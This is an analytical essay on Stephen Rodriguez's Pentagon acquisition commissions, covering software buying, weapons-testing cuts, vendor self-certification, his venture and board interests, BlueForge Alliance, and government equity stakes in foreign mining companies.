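Rodriguez explained on Building the Base that an acquisition officer who wants to buy a commercial product has to do "a mountain of paperwork", so many officers "hit the easy button" and buy from an established defense company. He thought, from his experience with the first commission, that incentives accounted for much of what people call the Pentagon's culture problem, even as they praise the same organization for having the best men and women in uniform. The published report is less consistent about culture, since its summary blames one that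 "favors building over buying".

His version is more useful because it suggests something to change. Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser who sat on the commission, wanted to abolish the paperwork and believed the defense secretary could remove many of the rules with a signature. McNamara and colleagues mostly proposed shifting the paperwork to anyone who wanted custom software. Those buyers would need extra justification and approval, and would have to publish the decision so that companies could appeal. This should work if paperwork influences what buyers choose.

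It would also create a lot of new paperwork. Program managers would have to document that they had pursued commercial options as far as practicable, and the authors listed twelve things this should include, from cost comparisons to plans for intellectual property. An officer who needs something no company sells would have a harder time than before. The authors also warned against "unrealistic demands for source code". The warning is sensible if such demands drive good companies away, but testers who can't see the code have less to examine.

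### Testing, and companies that certify themselves

The military tests systems in two main ways. Developmental testing checks during design whether a system meets its specifications, and operational testing checks whether troops can use it successfully in realistic combat conditions. Both still rely heavily on live ranges built decades ago, before anyone needed to test drone swarms or software that changes every week.

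McNamara and colleagues wanted the Test Resource Management Center, a Pentagon office responsible for testing infrastructure, to build simulated proving grounds for DIU and similar organizations. They also wanted developmental and operational testers to work in joint teams and share their data, and developers to receive information from systems in service.

They also wanted the center to explore "vendor self-certification", in which a mature company with advanced testing facilities could certify that its own product met standards the center had helped write. This would stop the Pentagon from being "a bottleneck to deployment". The proposal is limited, since the government would help set the standards and only some companies would qualify. But the seller would judge its own product and would be paid sooner if it passed.

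The paper's own example shows the difficulty. DIU uses the new simulations to test competing drone swarms, and the tests reveal faults that might include hostile code hidden in a commercial component. A company that bought the component in good faith might never have looked for such code.

In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), two former directors of the Pentagon's independent testing office, warned that a "glowing contractor report" can make a weapon look ready when independent tests would expose serious flaws. They added that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on equipment whose limits they don't know. AI makes this worse because it can give confident wrong answers and behave differently as its data changes. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), which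 they wrote with software engineer John Robert, gives the example of a contractor that certifies a drone as ready without testing it under electronic jamming.

Quitugua, a former Marine Corps pilot who works in cybersecurity, had raised the jamming problem that July and named the commission among those promoting a software-driven force. He argued that such a force tends to rely on working networks, which an enemy like China would attack first. He wanted the military to test prototypes against jamming and hacking before buying them in quantity.

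Schmidt and Guertin were defending their old office and were not writing about the commission's proposal. They agreed with much of the rest of its testing plan, including more simulation and earlier use of developmental test results. But their account of the F-35's simulator is a warning about the timetable. The first design failed, and the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft by the time a second design worked.

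### The testing office since 2025

Self-certification is safer when independent reviewers have enough staff to check the certificates. Two months after the commission reported, Hegseth sharply reduced the office best placed to do that, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. His May 27 order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), describes some of the office's work as redundant and an obstacle to getting the best systems to the troops quickly. He estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

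The order left 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader in an office that had employed 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows authorized civilian positions falling from 89 to 30, then rising to 45 by January 2026. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) gives a starting figure of 126, which does not match that table.

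The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. The remaining staff told GAO that they had too many programs, or programs outside their expertise. GAO warned of the risk of weapons with undocumented flaws, but did not say this had already happened. Staff also worried that the services could avoid some tests by using a fast-track route for prototypes. By February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 projects using that route.

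Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon's weapons testing office had removed its public annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They noted in their letter that Congress had since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job.

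McNamara and colleagues can't be blamed for the cuts, since they had asked for more testing capacity. Their diagnosis was also correct. In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for most major weapons still largely failed to involve testers early, a problem the commission's joint teams would have addressed. But their self-certification proposal depended on Pentagon supervision, and the Pentagon's ability to provide it has become less certain.

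The Pentagon's acquisition strategy of November 2025, quoted in *Engineering the Software-Defined Enterprise* (Simms, Guertin and colleagues, 2026), calls for approved "test pipelines" that can check continuous updates, and for as much simulation and automated testing as possible. Schmidt and Guertin supported this as a goal but thought the tools were too immature to replace experienced testers.

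### Acceleration and the risks of AI

On Building the Base, Schadlow said that she worried about what AI would mean for humanity and asked whether Rodriguez did too. He replied that the question was a little outside the commission's scope. In his view, people get lost in small policy debates about AI, drones, and nuclear and quantum technology when society first has to decide how far to speed up or slow down technology.

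Rodriguez didn't say exactly where he stood, but he leaned toward speed. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, had suggested that morning that he might favor slowing down if the technology were better understood. Rodriguez compared this to the politicians' remark about having to pass a bill to learn what is in it. He said people have to "develop the technology before we know what we should be scared of". It isn't quite clear where he stopped paraphrasing Karp and began speaking for himself, but he didn't object to the argument.

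Schadlow answered that slowing down was impossible. She said the technology would keep advancing, with good and bad effects, and she doubted that governments could keep up with it. If she is right, society doesn't have the choice Rodriguez described and can only decide how to deal with the effects.

Rodriguez's argument has some merit, because some faults in an AI system are hard to foresee before it is built. But building a system and giving it to the troops are separate decisions, and the argument supports only the first. Rodriguez's 2017 "Dreadnought" article praised a navy that studied submarine designs for decades and held off building them. The Pentagon could build a targeting system, test it hard to find its faults, and then wait to give it to the troops.

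Schmidt and Guertin warned that without independent tests, some flaws may surface only in combat. They did not have Rodriguez in mind, but the point is awkward for him because anyone who wants to develop AI first and discover its dangers afterwards needs good testers more than a cautious person does. Even good testers couldn't settle Schadlow's worry, since AI could harm society while working as its designers intended.

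Rodriguez came closer to the question of human control in June 2025, in *The Future of Software-Defined Warfare* (Evans, McNamara and Rodriguez, 2025), a podcast discussion of the commission's work. According to Quitugua, the guests wanted commanders to be able to trust, update and control their software in real time, which leaves open how much a weapon should decide on its own.

### How much the Pentagon took from the commission

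In July 2025 Gray and Rodriguez wrote that the software-defined warfare strategy, which Rodriguez had spent 18 months campaigning for, was "now foundational to the Pentagon's software strategy". They gave no evidence, and the dates make the claim doubtful.

Hegseth had signed the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025) on March 6, three weeks before the commission's report came out. In the memo, which does not mention the commission, he called software-defined warfare "the reality we find ourselves operating in today". He told the whole Pentagon to prefer the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules introduced in 2020 for buying software more quickly. He also made two flexible kinds of contracting the default, including the "other transaction" agreements Rodriguez had recommended in 2015.

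The commission may still have had some influence. Rodriguez was describing its ideas in public by December 2024, and its members included several former senior officials. But the Pentagon had many other sources for these ideas, including its own 2022 strategy.

Later policy moved in the same direction and sometimes went further. The authors had wanted to exempt most software from JCIDS, and the Pentagon then decided to end JCIDS altogether. The November strategy, with its automated testing and interchangeable modules, resembles the commission's second and third recommendations, though Simms and colleagues describe it as a response to an executive order. Rodriguez's claim is fair if he meant the general idea of software-defined warfare, but that idea had reached the Pentagon well before his commission did. Little evidence supports the claim if he meant the commission's own work.

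The policy has been hard to put into practice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meeting the Software Challenge* reported critics' warnings that the now mandatory software pathway could create its own problems. In its statement on the 2027 budget, the Senate Appropriations Committee still complained about the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology.

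## Investments, board seats and industrial policy, 2025 and 2026

Rodriguez has a financial interest in how quickly the Pentagon buys new technology. Besides his work on the commissions, he has invested in and advised defense start-ups. By July 2025 he chaired both a technology board at Booz Allen Hamilton and a nonprofit that spends hundreds of millions of dollars of Navy money a year. That month and in September 2026, he published articles on industrial policy that bear on those interests.

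### Venture capital and start-ups

DCVC is based in Palo Alto, California. An operating partner at a venture capital firm usually helps the companies the firm has invested in and doesn't run the fund. According to DCVC's biography, Rodriguez concentrates on dual-use technology, meaning products with both civilian and military customers.

The Atlantic Council puts him on the boards of fourteen venture-backed companies and names seven:

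- Applied Intuition makes software for self-driving vehicles, civilian and military.
- Chariot Defense makes battery power systems for troops in the field.
- Firestorm makes modular drones, partly by 3D printing.
- Kela Systems, an Israeli company, makes software that connects commercial sensors and AI to military systems.
- Smack Technologies makes AI for planning military operations.
- Ursa Major Technologies makes rocket engines and missile motors.
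- ZeroMark makes an aiming system that helps a rifle hit a drone.

At least four of these (Applied Intuition, Firestorm, Kela and Smack) sell AI or autonomous systems to armed forces.

Rodriguez probably does not sit on the boards of all fourteen companies. DCVC calls him a "board member, advisor, or observer" to more than a dozen companies. The Org lists him as an advisor to Applied Intuition, Ursa Major and Firestorm, and as a board member at Vantage Robotics, a small drone maker. A director votes and has legal duties to the company, an observer attends meetings without a vote, and an advisor may do little more than make introductions. These differences matter less for conflicts of interest, because start-ups often pay their advisors in shares.

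Rodriguez said on Building the Base that the obstacles that had frightened investors away from defense start-ups in 2014 were still there ten years later, but that investors had found they could "put money against that". This is why so many of these companies now pay for government-affairs staff, in-house or outside. A company with rich backers can therefore pay to get past some of the bureaucracy, while a small one with a good product but no Washington office still faces the same obstacles.

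### Booz Allen and BlueForge Alliance

The Defense Technology Board that Rodriguez chairs at Booz Allen is separate from the company's board of directors. His biographies don't say what it does or whether it pays him. Booz Allen sells a lot of AI work to the military. National Defense University's *Mr. Graham Gilmer*, a biography of one of the firm's executives, credits him with a 400-person team that builds AI for the Pentagon and ranks Booz Allen first among providers of AI services to the federal government. Companies usually write such biographies themselves, so the ranking is probably the firm's own.

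Public money also goes through BlueForge Alliance, a nonprofit in Bryan, Texas. Two professors at Texas A&M, Rodriguez's old university, founded it in 2022, according to Washington Technology's *Nonprofit awarded $950M Navy contract to boost submarine production* (2024). The Navy wants two Virginia-class attack submarines and one larger Columbia-class missile submarine a year. Oakley (2026), a GAO director, told Congress in *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* that shipyards were building the Virginia class at about half that rate in June 2025. BlueForge tries to close the gap from outside the shipyards by looking for suppliers with spare capacity, helping train workers, promoting manufacturing methods such as 3D printing, and running a recruiting campaign called BuildSubmarines.com.

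At first it worked as a subcontractor to General Dynamics Electric Boat, one of the two shipyards that build submarines. In September 2024 the Navy gave it a direct contract worth up to $980.7 million without competition, saying no other source could meet the need, according to Defense One's *Navy adds $1B to unconventional effort to boost sub production* (2024). The Navy added $400 million in June 2026 for work through September 2027, according to the Department of War's *Contracts for June 3, 2026* (2026).

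The 2024 award drew some mockery. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, suggested in *The Navy's Latest Billion Dollar Bailout for the Submarine Industry* that the Navy was paying nearly $1 billion for a job board. Military.com's *Amid Struggle to Build Subs, Navy Gives Company Running Ads and Website* (2024) pointed to BlueForge's sponsorship of a NASCAR team and compared the website's 1.7 million visitors in a year with 3.8 million for the Navy's recruiting site.

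The money pays for much more than the jibe about a job board suggests. In its *Financial Statements, Independent Auditor's Report and Reports Required by Government Auditing Standards*, BlueForge reported revenue of $480.2 million for the year to September 2024, up from $112.4 million the year before. It paid $400.9 million of that to subcontractors and $21.7 million in salaries. BlueForge mostly passes Navy money to other organizations, so what matters is who gets the money and what they do with it. The accounts don't name the subcontractors.

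BlueForge's auditors had already found weaknesses in how it chose suppliers. For fiscal 2023 they sampled 15 purchases. In four, BlueForge had skipped competition for reasons that federal rules don't allow, and in three it couldn't show that it had checked whether the government had barred the seller. The auditors questioned $12.6 million in costs, according to ProcurementExpress' *Finding 981186 (2023-001)* (2024), a copy of the finding. The government might refuse to cover questioned costs, but they aren't proof of waste or fraud. The next year's auditors marked the problem as corrected and reported no new ones, and ProcurementExpress' *Audit 398742* shows no findings for 2025 either. Rodriguez was chairman by July 2025, but his biographies don't say when he took over, so there is no basis for connecting him with the 2023 finding.

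It is harder to tell whether the spending produces submarines. BlueForge told Defense One that it tracks hiring, retention and the delivery of critical parts. But GAO found in 2024 that the Navy had not consistently defined the information it would need to judge its spending on suppliers. Defense One (2024) separately reported that BlueForge was helping the shipyards coordinate those suppliers. By 2026 the Pentagon had put more than $10 billion into the submarine industry since fiscal 2018, and GAO looked at 15 of the largest investments. Oakley testified that only three of the files contained any monthly updates and only two any quarterly reports. She was criticizing the Pentagon's oversight, not BlueForge, which had by then received two clean audits. Those audits show that BlueForge followed the rules and kept proper accounts, but they can't show whether a training program in one state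 got a submarine finished sooner in another.

### Titans, trailblazers and translators

In a July 2025 article, Rodriguez and Austin Gray, a co-founder of the autonomous-ship start-up Blue Water Autonomy, argued against replacing the big defense contractors with technology start-ups. They divided the industry into "titans" such as Lockheed Martin, "trailblazers" such as Palantir and the weapons start-up Anduril, and "translators" such as Booz Allen.

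They argued that each kind of company does something the others can't or won't. The titans can build a warship or a bomber, keep it running for decades and work on the most secret programs. The trailblazers risk private money, attract software engineers who want to see their code in use, and work on timelines of months. But a bomber loses much of its value if its mission-planning software takes years to update, and an algorithm is no use to a military that can't connect it safely to its equipment. Making that connection often takes a small, awkward engineering job that neither the titans nor the trailblazers want, so the translators take it on. The paper's example is Thunderdome, a Pentagon cybersecurity program in which Booz Allen adapts commercial products to military standards.

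They wanted the Pentagon to require open designs for major weapons from the start, so that software from many companies can compete to run on them. They also wanted contracts that make it easier for the different kinds of company to work together, and promotions for program managers who deliver quickly and get systems to work with each other. Most of this extends what Rodriguez wrote in 2015 about start-ups supplying technology through established contractors, but the integrator's part is new.

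The case for cooperation is sound, though limited. Few people think a software company could build a submarine, and the Pentagon's separate budgets for research and procurement do make joint work harder. The defense of the translators is weaker. The government was cutting consulting contracts at the time, and the paper warned that doing the work in-house would give citizens "a worse outcome", but it did not compare Booz Allen with civil servants on cost or quality. One could reasonably argue the opposite, since a Pentagon that can't connect its own systems will depend on outsiders to do it. The software commission had itself wanted the Pentagon to hire more of its own engineers.

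Rodriguez had ties to all three groups through Booz Allen, DCVC and BlueForge's work with shipbuilders, and the article concludes that the country needs all three. He may well believe this because he has seen each group at work, but it is also the conclusion least likely to upset anyone he works with. One of its proposals, however, is for open designs with common interfaces, which would make it easier to connect one company's software to another's equipment and should leave less work for integrators to sell.

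### Government stakes in foreign companies

By 2026 the US government was taking shares in companies as well as buying from them, mainly to reduce the country's dependence on China for minerals and computer chips. Rodriguez supported the policy but thought the government was a careless investor. In *Washington's Foreign Equity Bets Need Better Governance* (2026), he argued that taxpayers get less protection when their money goes to an unlisted foreign company than when it buys shares on an American stock exchange. The foreign company also gets American money and access to the American market without the compliance costs its American competitors bear.

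He proposed four standard terms for equity investments in unlisted foreign companies:

1. A majority of the board is independent of management.
2. An independent audit committee chooses and oversees the auditor.
3. The company provides audited financial statements.
4. The government gets a consent right if the company stops complying, which would normally mean that certain decisions need its approval.

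Rodriguez left out American exchanges' other requirements, such as compensation committees, because he thought they added cost without protecting the taxpayer. His request that Washington add some requirements was compatible with his ten years of asking it to drop others. He argued that agencies could move faster and price risk better if they had one set of terms ready instead of starting each negotiation from nothing.

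The first term would hold an unlisted mine in Mozambique to a tougher rule on its board than a foreign company on the New York Stock Exchange faces. As Rodriguez noted, a foreign company listed there needs an independent audit committee but may follow its home country's rules on the makeup of its board. An investor can ask for whatever it likes, but some companies with other sources of money would refuse.

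#### The Balama mine

His main example was Balama, a large mine in northern Mozambique that produces graphite, a mineral used in batteries. The mine belongs to an unlisted subsidiary of the Australian company Syrah Resources. In November 2024 the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), the federal agency that lends to and invests in projects abroad, made a $150 million loan for the mine and paid out the first $53 million. Unrest after Mozambique's election then stopped normal operations. In January 2025 the agency waived the resulting defaults and suspended further payments.

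In March 2026 the agency proposed to convert about $31 million of debt into shares. This would give it roughly 20 percent of Syrah and make it the second-largest shareholder, according to Miningmx's *US takes stake in graphite miner Syrah Resources*. The agency would also pay out another $15 million for Balama. The Rio Times' *US$205B US Agency Eyes Mozambique Graphite* (2026) reported that by October the closing had slipped to 2027.

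Rodriguez criticized the agency for putting its money into the subsidiary, where the operating risk was highest and outsiders could see least. The criticism is fair, and better accounts might have helped the agency decide what to do when the trouble came, but an audit committee could not have prevented the riots. The NYU Development Research Institute's *Allied Sovereign-Private Partnerships* treats the 2026 deal more favorably, as the rescue of a vital supplier whose business had become unprofitable because China was holding prices down. Better governance would not have raised those prices either.

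The case also fits the proposal poorly because the original financing was a loan, while the four terms are for equity. The agency now wants equity in Syrah itself, which is already listed in Australia. Rodriguez's other example, the Brazilian rare earths producer Serra Verde, fits better. It was privately held in February 2026, when the agency committed a $565 million loan with an option to take shares.

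#### Other proposals

Most other writers worried more about the government than about the companies. Crebo-Rediker (2026), a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, agreed in *The Shareholder State* that Washington should keep taking stakes in critical minerals. She argued that taxpayers should get a shareholder's returns if they bear a shareholder's risks. But she objected that the government had built a portfolio before deciding who may authorize an investment, how to value it, who manages it and when to sell. Rodriguez's terms would apply to one deal at a time and leave nearly all of those questions open.

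CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* gives more attention to political interference and favoritism. It cites the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel as an example of a safeguard. The government holds 9.9 percent but has no board seat and has agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. These terms limit the government's power as an owner, while Rodriguez wanted to give it more power when a company breaks the rules. The two ideas can work together if the consent right is narrow, but a minister or a White House aide could use a broad one to pressure a company.

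Rodriguez's four terms do not cover how officials choose the companies. Democrats and consumer advocates have warned that some of the mineral deals benefit the president's family and allies, according to E&E News' *Feds move to take equity stake in Tesla-linked graphite miner*. Any favoritism would occur in Washington before a deal is signed, so an independent board at the mine would not prevent it.

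The Atlantic Council paper *Reauthorize the DFC* (Hruby, 2025) describes an administration request for a $3 billion revolving equity fund to pay for the agency's shares, partly to deal with long-standing problems in how the federal budget counts such investments. Rodriguez's proposal has the advantage of being small. It mostly combines existing rules, and an agency could probably start writing them into its contracts while Congress debated the rest.

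### Conflicts of interest

Many of the companies Rodriguez works with would gain from the faster commercial buying that both his commissions proposed. The first commission wanted to open small-business research grants to companies owned by venture capital firms, which would directly help investors like DCVC. The second commission's preference for commercial software would help Applied Intuition and Smack.

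Booz Allen had an industry commissioner on the first commission, and Gray and Rodriguez praised the company at length in their 2025 article in Cogs of War, the defense technology section of War on the Rocks. Booz Allen supports that section, as War on the Rocks' *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2025) disclosed the month before the article, when the section's podcast began. Rodriguez holds a position at Booz Allen and is also on the magazine's board.

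Palantir has similar but looser connections. It too had an industry commissioner on the first commission, and Rodriguez used one of its products to explain software-defined warfare. It also runs a Navy-funded shipbuilding software program with BlueForge, which Defense and Munitions' *BlueForge Alliance* describes.

Rodriguez has been fairly open about much of this. The 2025 article lists his positions at Booz Allen, BlueForge and DCVC near the top, and he and Gray wrote that they had "a commercial interest" in a market that favored their companies. It does not mention that Booz Allen supports the section. In the 2026 article he described himself as an investor and board member at numerous companies in critical minerals and defense, but did not name them in that sentence. The seven companies in his Atlantic Council biography don't include a mining business, so readers can't tell whether he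 has a stake in a competitor of the foreign companies he wants to regulate.

The Atlantic Council publishes a list of its donors and requires them to accept its control over the content of work they fund. This helps protect against donors who want a particular conclusion, but it helps less when the project's director has his own business interests. In that case, a better safeguard would be to list those interests next to the recommendations they affect.

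There is still a good case for having someone like him do the work. People who have tried to sell to the Pentagon know what causes the delays, and a commission of only academics would probably have produced vaguer advice. Rodriguez also didn't decide the results alone, since other people wrote and endorsed both reports. The field is small, as shown by the procurement reform panel he joined in June 2025 (Atlantic Council, *Stephen Rodriguez Joins AI+Expo Panel on Government Procurement Reform*, 2025). It included executives from two technology companies and Eric Lofgren, a House Armed Services Committee staff member who had co-written the first commission's interim report.

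There is no evidence that Rodriguez steered a contract or a recommendation toward a company he had a stake in. His investments more likely influenced which problems he emphasized. An investor in start-ups regularly sees how slow buying hurts them, but has much less reason to notice the harm from buying products that don't work. The first commission's neglect of testing and the second's interest in self-certification can be explained without a conflict of interest, but people with nothing to sell might have examined both more closely.
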